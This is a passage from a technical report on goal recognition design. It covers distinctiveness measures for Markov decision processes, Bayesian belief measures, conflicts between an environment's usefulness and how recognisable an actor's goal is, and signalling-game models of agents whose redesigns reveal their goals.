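An MDP solver normally minimises expected cost, but this equation maximises it to find the longest ambiguity. The value could be infinite if an actor could cycle forever without ruling out any goal. Wayllace and colleagues argue that this can't happen. Goals never return to H once they have left it, so an endless cycle would consist entirely of actions that are optimal for some goal still in H, but an optimal policy for reaching a goal never cycles forever at a cost.

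The augmented process can be much larger than the original because it can contain up to 2ⁿ versions of each state for n goals. In practice, the actor can reach only some of these versions, and one calculation replaces separate ones for every pair of goals and every shared policy. On one grid with three goals and a budget of two removals, the 2016 method took nearly four hours, while the fastest new method took five seconds.

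### When the corrected value is too high

Wayllace's thesis later identified a problem with the 2017 measure too. The equation maximises over actions separately in each augmented state, so the maximising actions after two different outcomes may belong to actors with different goals.

Her example has four goals that share a first step, which leads to one of two places with equal probability. Actors heading for the first two goals stay ambiguous for three steps in total after one outcome and two after the other. These numbers are reversed for the other two goals, so each actor is ambiguous for 2.5 steps on average. The augmented MDP gives 3 because it combines the longer path after each outcome, although no actor with a single goal would follow both.

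The 2017 method therefore gives only an upper bound in such cases. Wayllace fixes this by tracking which goals and which optimal policies remain possible, and calculating the expected ambiguity of each policy separately. This gives the exact value, but in the worst case the program has to evaluate every optimal policy. She also mentions a simpler solution, which is to build one augmented process for each goal, leave out the states where that goal is no longer possible, and take the largest result.

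The upper bound's error depends on the probabilities. If the first outcome in the example has a probability of 0.9, the exact wcd rises to 2.9, while the 2017 method still gives 3.

Separate values for each goal are useful in their own right when the designer is also the actor, because the actor knows its own goal. If that goal is clear from the first step, a long ambiguity between two other goals does not affect how soon the observer recognises it.

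### Averaging over the goals

Even an exact wcd measures only the most ambiguous case, however unlikely that case is. Suppose an actor's goal is A, B or C, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The routes to B and C share their first six steps, and the route to A differs from them at the first step. The wcd is 6, although 80% of actors reveal their goal with their first step.

The 2017 paper therefore introduces expected-case distinctiveness (ecd), which is meant to be the average number of steps before the goal is revealed. It uses the same augmented states, but replaces the maximum with an average over actions:

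E(s, H) = Σ P(a) × Σ f(s, a, s′) × [C(s, a, s′) + E(s′, H ∩ G(a))]

The probability P(a) is proportional to the total prior probability of the goals for which a is optimal, and the probabilities of the optimal actions in a state add up to 1. An action that leaves fewer than two goals possible adds nothing, because it reveals the goal. The ecd is the value of E at the start. In the example, the action towards A has probability 0.8 and adds 0. The action towards B and C has probability 0.2 and begins six ambiguous steps, so ecd = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

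The ecd is never higher than the all-goals wcd because it is an average over the same possibilities. In the example with g₀, g₁ and g₂, the ecd is about 1.67 if the goals are equally likely, while the wcd is 2.

The 2017 experiments gave all goals equal weight and allowed one or two removals. The table again shows how many of the solved instances improved.

| Domain (2017) | What can go wrong | wcd, k = 1 | ecd, k = 1 | wcd, k = 2 | ecd, k = 2 |
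|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | actor lands in a neighbouring cell | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Grid navigation | actor stays where it is | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blocksworld | block slips | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Coloured blocks | block slips | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Boxworld | truck reaches the wrong city | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

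The largest proportional cut in wcd was from 4.4 to 2.2, on a navigation grid with a budget of two. Three domains showed no improvement. Wayllace and colleagues explain that each goal there had only one or two optimal policies, and removing an action from any of them would have raised the expected cost of reaching the goal. The requirement to leave the actor's costs unchanged, rather than the size of the budget, prevented any improvement.

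In one instance with coloured blocks, two removals left wcd at 14.6 but reduced ecd from 10.2 to 7.9. Wayllace and colleagues suggest using ecd to choose between redesigns with the same wcd. Such a tie-breaker would often be needed, because small budgets usually left wcd unchanged.

In the experiments with a budget of one, the 2017 correction changed the value on four of the 17 instances that both the old and the new method finished. The largest difference was between values of 7.3 and 8.1. All four instances were in Room or Boxworld, where a failed move can take the actor somewhere unintended. The two methods always agreed on the navigation grids, where a failure only causes delay.

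### What an average number of steps leaves out

In *Active Goal Recognition Design*, Gall, Ruml and Keren (2021) study an observer who changes the environment while the actor is moving. They argue for ecd with an example that has three goals, A, B and C. One route to B passes through A, and another shares just as many steps with the route to C. Blocking the route through A makes actors that want A recognisable from their first step. This lowers ecd by a third if the three goals are equally likely, but wcd doesn't change because B and C are as hard to tell apart as before. A designer who looks only at wcd would therefore reject the modification.

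But ecd does not account for how much time remains after the observer recognises the goal. In another of their examples, an actor heading for A takes three steps and may reveal its goal only on the last, while one heading for C takes four and reveals its goal by the third. Blocking an ambiguous route to A reduces ecd by the same amount as blocking one to C, but it is more urgent because the actor may otherwise reach A before the observer can respond.

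Gall and colleagues therefore propose measuring the fraction of the plan that the actor has completed when its goal becomes clear. On average, blocking the route to A lowers this fraction from 2/3 to 1/3 for actors that want A. Blocking the route to C lowers it only from 1/2 to 1/4 for actors that want C. They add that the right measure depends on the use. A wildlife photographer who needs a fixed amount of time to set up a camera would care how many minutes are left, not what fraction of its journey the animal has completed.

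Gall and colleagues also note that ecd calculates action probabilities differently from their own model. In ecd, those probabilities depend on which goals an action suits, but not on how many optimal plans for each goal begin with that action. The following example, worked out for this report, shows how much this can matter. A robot stands on a large open floor where moves never fail. Its goal is equally likely to be a window eight cells straight ahead or a dock six cells ahead and six to the right, and it is equally likely to take any of the shortest routes to its goal. There is one shortest route to the window and 924 to the dock.

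A robot heading for the window makes six ambiguous moves, because a robot heading for the dock could also go forward six times before turning. Half of all robots head for the window, and they alone contribute 3 to the average number of ambiguous moves, which is about 3.4. The ecd equation gives only 1.8 because it assigns a forward move a probability of 2/3 at every step. In fact, the more times a robot has gone forward, the more likely it is to be heading for the window and to continue forward. The equation gave the correct average in the example with A, B and C, where each goal had a single best route, but its result may be far from the true average when goals differ in how many good routes they have.

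### Observers who are nearly sure

Both wcd and ecd treat every step as ambiguous until only one goal remains. On the open floor, though, an observer would learn a good deal before then. Few of the shortest routes to the dock begin with several forward moves in a row, so each forward move is evidence for the window.

Gall and colleagues show how to calculate the observer's posterior, which is the probability of each goal given the actions so far. They take the probability of an action under goal g to be the share of g's remaining optimal plans that begin with that action. Bayes' rule then gives these values for a robot that keeps moving forward:

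| Forward moves so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the window | 50% | 67% | 81% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Entropy in bits | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The wcd is 6, and only the seventh forward move rules out the dock. But an observer who needs only 95 per cent confidence can act after the fourth, when the robot is halfway to the window. Whether 95 per cent is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. It is probably enough for someone deciding whether to step aside, but may not be for a guard deciding whether to lock a door.

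The last row of the table gives the entropy of the posterior, a standard measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H(G | o) = −Σ P(g | o) × log₂ P(g | o)

Here G is the unknown goal, o is the observations so far, and the sum runs over the goals. Entropy is 0 when the observer is certain and 1 bit when two goals are equally likely. Entropy is most useful with three or more goals. An observer who gives three goals probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 per cent has an entropy of 0.16 bits, while one who considers them equally likely has 1.58 bits. A step count is the same for both observers, since neither has ruled out any goal.

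Entropy describes the observer's uncertainty after one particular sequence of observations. A designer has to evaluate a layout before anyone has moved, and can do so with the mutual information between the goal and the actor's behaviour:

I(G; O) = H(G) − the average of H(G | o) over all the sequences o that might occur

This is how much watching the actor is expected to reduce the observer's uncertainty. The designer can account for timing by calculating it for the first step, the first two steps and so on. On the open floor, the first four moves provide 0.90 of the 1 bit that the observer lacks. In the example with A, B and C, the initial uncertainty is 0.92 bits and the first step removes 0.72. The remaining 0.2 bits come from the one-in-five chance that the actor is heading for B or C, which the observer can't yet tell apart. A wcd of 6 doesn't show that most of the information comes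 from the first step.

Mutual information also counts evidence that makes a goal less likely without ruling it out. Suppose slips are so common that a robot heading for the window ends up further left after 80 per cent of its moves, and one heading for the dock after 20 per cent. The observer sees only where the robot ends up. Any sequence of positions is possible for either goal, so a method based on elimination would treat the trip as ambiguous. But three shifts to the left in a row are 64 times as likely if the robot is heading for the window, so an observer who initially thought the two goals equally likely would now be 98 per cent sure it was the window.

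An observer's belief can have low entropy and still be wrong. About 3 per cent of the robots heading for the dock on the open floor start with four forward moves, and at that point the observer is 97 per cent sure that they are going to the window. Scoring only the probability of the true goal can avoid this problem. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) uses such a score, called convergence, taken from earlier work by Vered and others. If T is the length of the task and τ is the first moment after which the probability of the true goal stays at or above a chosen threshold, the score is (T − τ)/T, or 0 if there is no such moment. With a threshold of 95 per cent, a robot that goes straight to the window scores (8 − 4)/8 = 0.5. Because the probability has to stay at or above the threshold, the observer gets no credit for a correct guess that later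 evidence overturns.

All the measures based on belief depend on assumptions about how actors choose among equally good routes. If robots heading for the dock always went forward six cells before turning, an observer who knew this habit would keep the probability of the window at 50 per cent until the seventh move. The wcd would still be 6, because it depends on which routes are optimal, not on how often robots take them.

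## When does a more useful environment hide the goal?

In the living room, the routes to the window and the dock both crossed the polished patch, so a high-friction tile made the trip easier and cut the observer's wait from 4 steps to 3.25. The same tile can lengthen the wait if the robot avoided the patch before the tile was there and crosses it afterwards. The example below, which uses invented figures, shows how.

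### A corridor that two goals share

A robot is equally likely to be heading for a window or a charging dock. Each goal has a private 10-step route on which moves never fail, and the two routes leave the starting point in different directions. A slippery corridor, four cells long, lies straight ahead. Each attempt to cross a cell succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. Moves fail the same way in the vacuum domain of Keren and colleagues. The corridor ends at a fork, and either goal is two steps from there, on which moves never fail. Every attempted move costs 1.

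A cell takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of a trip through the corridor is:

4/p + 2

When p = 0.4, this comes to 12. The robot instead takes a private route with a cost of 10, and its first step reveals the goal.

If better grip raises p to 0.8, the corridor takes an average of 4/0.8 + 2 = 7 steps, so the robot uses it and saves 3. But a robot heading for the window now behaves exactly like one heading for the dock until it reaches the fork, which takes 5 steps on average. The observer learns nothing from failed attempts, because they are equally likely for both goals. At the fork, the observer still gives each goal the 50 per cent probability it had at the start.

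The figure of 5 does not depend on which measure of distinctiveness the observer uses. Wayllace and colleagues showed in 2017 that their corrected wcd agrees with the earlier version when there are only two goals, and that ecd equals wcd when the augmented process has a single policy, as it does here. The actual wait varies. The robot gets through in the minimum of four steps on 41 per cent of trips and needs more than six on about 10 per cent.

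The observer also has less time to respond. After the step that reveals the goal, nine steps remain on a private route but only one on the corridor route. Someone who needs three steps' notice to clear a box away from the dock would have enough time before the floor is improved, but not afterwards.

### A small gain can hide the goal for a long time

The corridor becomes the better route when its average of 4/p + 2 steps falls below the private route's 10, which happens when p passes 0.5. At p = 0.49, the robot takes a private route and reveals its goal at once. At p = 0.51, it takes the corridor, which averages 9.84 steps and hides its goal for an average of 7.84 of them. The robot therefore saves only 0.16 steps on average by switching to the route that hides its goal.

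Beyond that point, more grip helps both the robot and the observer. Raising p from 0.51 to 0.8 shortens the observer's wait from 7.84 steps to 5, and a perfect floor shortens it to 4 and reduces the robot's cost to 6. Among the floors the robot would use, the observer is worst off with one that is barely good enough for the robot to choose it. Whether better grip hides the goal therefore depends on where p starts and where it ends.

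The sudden jump at 0.5 comes from the assumption that actors are optimal. In a simple model of imperfect choice, the robot picks one of its two sensible routes at the start, with probabilities proportional to e^(−cost), and keeps to it. At p = 0.4, it chooses the corridor 12 per cent of the time, so its goal stays hidden for 1.2 steps on average. The average rises to 4 steps at p = 0.5 and 4.8 at p = 0.8. The conflict remains, but it builds up gradually, and the goal is sometimes hidden even below 0.5.

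The result can reverse if the actor tolerates small detours. In the airport hall, Keren and colleagues calculate that a tolerance of two extra steps raises wcd from 4 to 6, and that reducing it to 0 takes three barriers. In the corridor room, a robot that accepts an expected cost up to 2 above the minimum may already use the slippery corridor, where its goal stays hidden for 10 steps on average. With better grip, the private routes exceed even this robot's limit, so all trips go through the faster corridor. If the robot never doubles back, the longest expected wait falls from 10 steps to 5, so better grip now helps the observer as well.

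### Other ways to change the same room

The next table returns to optimal robots and compares several redesigns of the room.

| Room | Route taken | Expected cost | Expected steps before the goal is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, p = 0.4 | private | 10 | 0 |
| Better grip, p = 0.8 | corridor | 7 | 5 |
| Better grip and a separate lane for each goal | own lane | 7 | 0 |
| Private routes shortened to 6, p = 0.4 | private | 6 | 0 |
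| Better grip, corridor blocked | private | 10 | 0 |
| Better grip, only the dock's branch of the fork blocked | corridor to window, private to dock | 7 or 10 | 0 |
| Private routes blocked, p = 0.4 | corridor | 12 | 10 |

Separate lanes remove the conflict. The robot keeps the whole saving from better grip, and the observer can infer the goal from its choice of lane. This works only if each lane leads to one goal. If both lanes still met at the fork, either would suit either goal, and the observer would learn nothing from the robot's choice. The observer must also see which lane the robot is trying to enter. An observer who sees only the robot's position has to wait for the first successful move, which adds a quarter of a step on average.

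Neither standard design problem would lead to this room. In the original room the lanes have no effect, since nobody uses the corridor. Once the grip is better, the lanes do not reduce the cost of the trip, so an ER-UMD designer seeking the lowest-cost design among the best ones would leave them out. A GRD designer who starts from the original room finds a wcd of 0 and has no reason to change anything.

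Shortening the private routes gives the lowest cost in the table and keeps wcd at 0. The robot has no reason to use the corridor, which still costs 12. Improving the grip as well would make no difference unless the floor became perfect. The corridor would then also cost 6, and the robot might take either route. Even with this redesign, an observer who needs a fixed amount of notice gets less warning, because five steps remain after the first one instead of nine.

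A designer who can only improve the floor must therefore choose between an easy trip and a recognisable goal, while one who can also build lanes or shorten the private routes doesn't have to. The conflict depends as much on which modifications are available as on the room or the two aims.

### What barriers cost

Blocking the gripped corridor sends the robot back to its private routes. Its first step then reveals the goal again, but the cost of the trip rises from 7 to 10.

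A smaller barrier achieves the same result with a smaller increase in average cost. If the designer blocks only the branch from the fork to the dock, robots heading for the window still use the corridor and those heading for the dock take their private route, so the two kinds of trip differ from the first step. The average cost rises by 1.5 to 8.5, and the whole increase falls on robots heading for the dock.

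Goal recognition design usually forbids any change that lengthens the best route to a goal, which rules out both barriers. Each goal in the gripped room has only one best route, as in the domains where Wayllace and colleagues could not improve wcd. The airport hall is easier because passengers have many equally short routes, so the managers can block some and leave others open. The 2020 survey by Keren and colleagues also mentions a looser rule that allows routes to lengthen up to a set limit. In the corridor room, a limit of 3 extra steps would allow either barrier, but a limit of 2 would allow neither.

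Spare routes are useful to a designer, but they can make goals harder to recognise while they remain open. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested several recognisers on a grid where a goal often had many equally good paths. One recogniser, which counts an action against a goal only if the action is very unlikely for that goal, had a precision of 0.53 on this grid, compared with 0.69 for an established planning-based method.

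Barriers can also harm both the robot and the observer. If someone blocks the private routes in the original room, the robot has to use the slippery corridor, its cost rises from 10 to 12, and its goal stays hidden for 10 steps. When Keren and colleagues introduced goal recognition design in 2014, they justified the rule that costs must stay unchanged as a way to preserve "user comfort". The rule also protects the observer. If removing actions leaves the lowest cost of each goal unchanged, every plan that is optimal afterwards was already optimal before, so no new overlap between goals can appear and wcd cannot rise.

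### Why the two aims can move together or apart

For a goal g in an environment ε, let c*(g, ε) be the lowest expected cost of reaching g, and let Π*(g, ε) be the set of policies that achieve that cost. The actor's utility depends on c*(g, ε) for its actual goal. The recognisability of that goal depends on how Π*(g, ε) compares with the corresponding sets for the other goals. A modification can change the lowest cost without changing which policies achieve it, or the reverse, so utility and recognisability can change independently.

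In the corridor room, if both private routes have length r, the formulas are:

expected cost = min(r, 4/p + 2)

expected steps hidden = 0 if r < 4/p + 2, and 4/p if r > 4/p + 2

An improvement to the room creates a conflict only when it draws the robot from a private route into the shared corridor. If the robot stays on a private route, shortening that route saves steps and still reveals the goal at once. If it stays in the corridor, making the corridor less slippery saves steps for both the robot and the observer. A change that draws the robot out of the corridor and onto a private route also helps both. In the gripped room, for example, shortening the private routes to 6 lowers the cost from 7 to 6 and the wait from 5 steps to 0.

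A popular shortcut hides a robot's goal only if it is also the best route to at least one other goal. If the private route to the dock were 6 steps long and the one to the window 10, better grip would bring only the robots heading for the window into the corridor, so anyone who saw a robot enter would know where it was going.

These conditions suggest that conflict should be common where places are far apart and share their main connections, and rare where each place has its own route. The ER-UMD experiments don't show how common it is in practice, because they measured only the actor's costs and not how much of the savings came from moving actors onto shared routes.

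A useful environment can hide a goal for only a limited time. Keren and colleagues proved in 2014 that wcd is never greater than the second-highest optimal cost among the goals. Two goals can share at most the whole optimal path to the lower-cost one, and the two highest-cost goals allow the longest such path. Their proof covers actions that never fail, but the same argument works for expected costs when there are two goals. Reducing the expected cost of both trips therefore lowers the upper bound on the wait, even when it increases the wait. In the gripped room, the bound is 7 steps and the wait is 5.

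### When failed moves leave misleading evidence

In the corridor, a failed action always leaves the robot in place. Wheel slippage can also move a robot sideways, and Wayllace and colleagues cited it in 2016 as a reason to study actions with uncertain outcomes. The 2020 survey describes an airport passenger who reaches the intended cell only 80 per cent of the time and otherwise ends up in a neighbouring one. A step to the right therefore does not prove that the passenger wants to reach the gates on the right.

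Better grip can then help the observer by making the robot's movements more reliable evidence of its goal. Suppose the slippery patch is at the starting point, where the private routes diverge. A robot that tries to go left ends up on the left 80 per cent of the time and on the right otherwise, and vice versa. An observer who sees only where the robot ends up is 80 per cent sure of the goal after the first move. If a tile makes the move succeed 95 per cent of the time, the observer is 95 per cent sure, and the robot has to return from the wrong side less often. The tile helps both the robot and the observer because it makes the separate routes more reliable without drawing the robot onto a shared one.

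### Goals that watching cannot separate

The overlap between two goals can be complete. A robot may go to the dock either to charge or to wait for a repair, for example. If both goals have the same best policies, every sequence of observations is equally likely under either goal:

P(o | charge) = P(o | repair), and therefore P(charge | o) = P(charge)

The mutual information between the goal and the behaviour is 0, so the observer is as uncertain about the goal after the trip as before it. Better cameras or a longer observation period would not help. The observer could rely only on prior knowledge, such as how often the robot needs repairs.

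Goals that share many actions are a less serious problem, because the overlap can delay or complicate recognition without making it impossible. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* also included the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs. Many moves in the puzzle belong to plans for several goals, which made recognition especially difficult for the planning-based method. Yet one of the new recognisers identified the correct goal every time when it saw the full optimal sequence of moves.

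Whether two goals have the same best policy depends partly on the environment. If the householder installs a repair stand on the other side of the room, an observer can tell the robot's purpose from where it goes. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) studies a different remedy, in which a leader offers incentives that make different types of agent behave differently. One experiment used a 10-by-10 grid and five types, which differed in how often their moves went astray and how much they valued red and yellow flags. The leader could attach incentives to actions in 20 cells, and the experiment compared this approach with a recogniser that watched the same types without incentives. Such incentives change what the agents are rewarded for, which no modification in ER-UMD does.

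Different behaviour can also look the same to an observer who sees only part of it. Keren and colleagues' 2019 paper includes a version of the airport hall with some sensors missing. The barrier still makes passengers turn left or right immediately, but the observer misses that first step, so wcd is 1 instead of 0. Adding one sensor to the right of the entrance brings it back to 0. A sensor is an unusually convenient modification because it reveals the goal sooner without affecting any passenger's route. It would be useless for the robot at the dock, where there is no difference in behaviour to detect.

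### The caged robot

A robot can also be perfectly predictable but useless. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, point out that a robot locked in a cage behaves in a completely explicable way, but the cost of achieving its goals becomes infinite. They therefore include the robot's costs among the quantities the designer tries to minimise.

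Their remark concerns explicable behaviour, but a cage hides the robot's goal. A caged robot stays where it is whether its goal is the window or the dock, so an observer can predict everything it does and still have no evidence about which goal it has. In Bayesian terms, watching it is as uninformative as watching a robot whose two possible goals have the same best policy.

The definition of wcd doesn't handle a caged robot well, because the robot has no plans for reaching either goal and so there are no shared paths to measure. A program that returned 0 whenever it found no shared paths would rate the cage as highly as the airport fountain. Any finite limit on the increase in the robot's costs rules the cage out.

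## What does the agent's choice of redesign reveal?

All the measures described so far count from when the actor begins to move, after the modifications are in place. But if the robot itself pushed a chair out of the path to the window, the person in the doorway may have a good idea of where it is going before it sets off.

### When a modification counts as evidence

Seeing a modification m changes an observer's beliefs about the actor's goal g only if the probability of that modification given the goal, P(m | g), differs between goals. In most goal recognition design it can't differ, because the designer doesn't know the goal. The airport managers put up one fountain for all passengers, so its presence is not evidence of where any particular passenger is going.

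How much a redesign reveals about the agent's goal depends on what the designer knew when making it, regardless of who the designer was. A robot that tidies a room before it is given an errand reveals nothing about the errand by tidying. But if a householder who knows the errand clears the way for the robot, the change reveals as much as it would if the robot had known the errand and made the change itself.

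*Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Myerson, 1983) studies a similar problem in economics. A principal with private information sets the rules under which subordinates will work. To conceal the information, the principal must choose the same rules whatever the information is, but the information may affect which rules the principal prefers. A robot that redesigns its own room has the same dilemma, since it can't both fit the room to its goal and make the same changes for every goal.

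The ER-UMD and GRD models described earlier leave this evidence out. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* treats a finished design as evidence of how the environment works, but not of its designer's goal.

### Updating on a cleared path

The following example uses invented figures. An observer considers the window and the dock equally likely. A robot bound for the window shortens the window route with probability 0.8, and one bound for the dock does so with probability 0.1. If the observer sees the change, Bayes' rule gives:

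P(window | change) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89

If the robot alters the route, the observer is 89 per cent sure of the goal before the robot takes a step. Leaving the route alone lowers the probability that the goal is the window to 0.10/0.55, or 18 per cent. On average, the robot's decision gives the observer 0.40 of the 1 bit needed to identify the goal.

The result depends on the prior. If one errand in ten were to the window, the same change would raise the probability of that errand to only 47 per cent. The result also depends on whether the observer knows who made the change. Suppose the observer arrives late, finds the route clear, and knows that the householder clears it half the time regardless of the robot's errand. The probability that the robot is going to the window is then 62 per cent.

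An observer could estimate figures like 0.8 and 0.1 from the costs. In the living room, pushing the chair aside costs 2 and shortens the trip to the window from 7 to 4. This example assumes that pushing the chair doesn't change the length of a trip to the dock. If the robot chooses with probabilities proportional to e^(−cost), as in the model of imperfect choice used for the corridor, it pushes the chair 73 per cent of the time when going to the window and 12 per cent of the time when going to the dock. An observer who saw the push would be 86 per cent sure that the robot was going to the window.

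An observer can't infer a robot's goal from a modification that robots make equally often for every goal. Improving the grip in the shared corridor helps equally on the way to either goal, so it doesn't reveal which one the robot has. A robot that shortens only the private route to its goal reveals that goal at once. If the shortened route takes six steps, the observer has all six in which to respond, compared with five if the first step had been the first clue.

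A change that is equally useful for every goal can still reveal the agent's goal. Suppose the robot can make only one change, and a tile at the starting point saves 0.75 steps whatever the goal. A robot bound for the dock can instead remove an obstacle that adds three steps to its route, but a robot bound for the window has no better option than the tile. Only robots bound for the window will lay the tile, so laying it reveals the goal.

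Extending wcd to cover such choices would be fairly simple. DesignComp already treats modifications as the first actions of the actor's plan, so one could measure the longest beginning that two such plans share, including the design actions. In the tile example, the two plans differ from the first design action, so this extended wcd would be 0.

### Signals that cost different amounts

So far, the robot has changed the room purely for its own convenience. If it expects the observer to draw conclusions from the changes, it may change the room differently, and the observer has to take this into account.

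Game theorists call this a signalling game. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the standard version, in which a sender knows its own type and chooses a signal, and a receiver sees the signal but not the type, and then acts. Here the type is the robot's goal and the signal is its choice of modification. In equilibrium, each type of sender chooses its best signal given how the receiver responds, and the receiver chooses its best action given beliefs derived from the senders' strategies by Bayes' rule. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the receiver learns the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing from it.

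*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the classic example. Some workers have a productivity of 1 and others of 2, but employers can't tell them apart when hiring. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the more productive ones only y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't study if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive ones will if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2, and the employers' beliefs about who is more productive are then correct.

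Education separates the two groups because it takes one group more effort than the other. If it took everyone the same effort, all workers would respond to the wage offer in the same way. For the robot, the relevant measure is the effort a modification takes minus the effort it saves, which differs between goals whenever the modification helps with one more than another.

Three other observations of Spence's apply to the room. A worker need not think of studying as signalling, just as a robot can unintentionally reveal its goal by clearing a path. If education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal, like better grip in the shared corridor. Signalling may also fail to separate workers because no signal of the right size exists. If education came only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would not distinguish the productive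 workers and three would cost them too much. A robot that can make only a few modifications may have the same difficulty.

### A game with one chair

Spence's workers all want employers to think they are productive, whereas a robot may want the observer either to know its goal, whatever it is, or not to know it. The following constructed game covers both cases.

The robot is equally likely to be going to the window or the dock. Pushing the chair lowers the robot's utility by 2 but raises it by 3 if the trip is to the window, so the net effect is a gain of 1 on a window trip and a loss of 2 on a dock trip. The observer sees whether the chair has moved and must decide, before the robot sets off, to prepare the window, prepare the dock or wait. The observer gains 1 by preparing the right place, loses 2 by preparing the wrong one and gets 0 by waiting, so preparing a place is better than waiting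 only if the observer is more than two-thirds sure the robot is going there.

The robot's payoff changes by k if the observer prepares the robot's destination. The value of k is positive if the robot benefits from being understood and negative if it benefits from privacy.

| Robot's goal and choice | Payoff if the observer prepares the right place | Payoff otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Window, pushes the chair | 1 + k | 1 |
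| Window, leaves the chair | k | 0 |
| Dock, pushes the chair | −2 + k | −2 |
| Dock, leaves the chair | k | 0 |

Suppose the robot pushes the chair only when bound for the window, so the observer prepares the window if the chair has moved and the dock if it hasn't. A robot bound for the window gets 1 + k by pushing the chair. If it left the chair, the observer would prepare the dock and the robot would get 0, so it pushes as long as k ≥ −1. A robot bound for the dock gets k by leaving the chair and would get −2 by pushing it, so it leaves the chair as long as k ≥ −2. Both conditions hold when k ≥ −1, and the robot's choice then reveals its goal.

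This includes robots with a mild preference for privacy. At k = −0.5, a robot heading for the window would prefer to hide its goal from the observer, but it still pushes the chair because it values the shorter route more.

When k is below −1, the robot does better by keeping its goal secret. It leaves the chair where it is whatever its goal, so the observer still gives each goal a 50 per cent chance and waits, and the robot gets 0. A robot bound for the window gives up a gain of 1 to keep its goal secret.

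This pooling equilibrium depends on what the observer would think if the chair did move. Bayes' rule doesn't determine this belief, because no robot moves the chair in this equilibrium. Sobel describes several ways to restrict such beliefs. One, the intuitive criterion, rules out any type that could not possibly gain from the unexpected signal. A robot bound for the dock would lose 2 by pushing the chair even if the observer drew the wrong conclusion, so the observer should infer that the robot is bound for the window.

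When k is −2 or lower, there is a second pooling equilibrium in which the robot always pushes the chair. Even a robot bound for the dock pushes it, losing 2 on a change it can't use, because leaving the chair would reveal its goal. The observer learns nothing in either equilibrium, but the robot's average payoff is 0 in the first and −0.5 in the second. Sobel notes that signalling games typically have many equilibria, so knowing the payoffs may not be enough to predict which changes a secretive robot will make.

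A robot that benefits from being understood can also end up with a wasteful convention. If k is at least 2, there is an equilibrium in which robots bound for the dock push the chair and those bound for the window leave it in place. The observer still learns the goal, but both kinds of robot would be better off if they swapped actions.

### Committing to a rule in advance

A robot may do better if it can commit to a rule before it learns its errand. At k = −0.8, the separating choices give it 0.2 when it is going to the window and −0.8 when it is going to the dock, an average of −0.3. A rule never to touch the chair would give it 0. But unless something enforced the rule, the robot would break it to gain 0.2 once it learned it was going to the window.

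Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2023), in *Signaling with Commitment*, study senders who can commit, before learning the state, to a strategy that gives the probability of each action in each state. Kamenica (2019) reviews Bayesian persuasion, a related theory that also gives the sender more power to commit than an ordinary signalling game does.

A random rule can be better than a fixed one. Suppose the robot commits to pushing the chair on slightly under half of its trips to the window and never on trips to the dock. An observer who finds the chair in place is then slightly less than two-thirds sure that the robot is going to the dock, and waits. This rule reveals some of the robot's trips to the window but keeps all its trips to the dock private. At k = −0.8, the robot's average payoff is about 0.05, slightly more than it would get by never touching the chair.

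If an agent changes the room before learning its goal, the change can't reveal anything about that goal. But when the agent only commits to a rule beforehand and changes the room after learning the goal, the change still depends on the goal, and an observer who knows the rule can learn from it.

### Signals that cost nothing

Some changes make no difference to any trip, such as switching on a lamp. If the robot can do this without losing any utility, economists call the signal cheap talk. A robot that wants to be understood can turn the lamp on to mean the window and leave it off to mean the dock, or the reverse, as long as the observer knows the convention. But Sobel points out that cheap talk can fail even when both sides want it to succeed. If the observer ignores the lamp, the robot has no reason to use it informatively and may use it at random, which would justify the observer in ignoring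 it.

In equilibrium, a secretive robot's use of the lamp can't reveal its goal. If lamplight led the observer to prepare the window, a robot bound for the window would leave the lamp off, and lamplight would no longer be a sign of the window. Such a robot's goal can show in changes that help with its errand, but not in changes that make no difference to it.

Between these extremes, the two sides' interests partly coincide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender whose private information is a single number. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the number lies in. The paper shows that, under further assumptions, the receiver does better in the equilibrium with the most ranges as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

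### When the observer changes what the actor knows

The designer has no such dilemma if it is the observer, because an observer who doesn't know the goal can't reveal it. Keren, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Information Shaping for Enhanced Goal Recognition of Partially-Informed Agents*, consider an observer who leaves the environment unchanged. The actor knows only part of the environment, while the observer knows all of it but doesn't know the actor's goal. Before the actor starts, the observer can choose a limited number of true facts to tell the actor.

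The example is a grid with hidden pits and monsters. The actor plans its route using optimistic assumptions about unknown cells, but enters a cell only when it knows the cell is safe. If several routes look equally short, it prefers the one that requires the fewest assumptions. An actor bound for the first goal starts by moving up, while one bound for the second may move up or right. In the worst case, the actor runs into warnings of danger, turns back and gets stuck after four steps, with its goal still unclear.

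If the observer tells the actor that a cell on the right-hand route is safe, an actor bound for the second goal always moves right, so its first step reveals its goal and wcd falls from 4 to 0. If the observer also reveals a safe cell on the other route, moving up becomes equally attractive again and wcd returns to 4. Telling the actor everything also gives a wcd of 4. More knowledge can therefore make an actor's goal harder to recognise, as a better floor did in the corridor.

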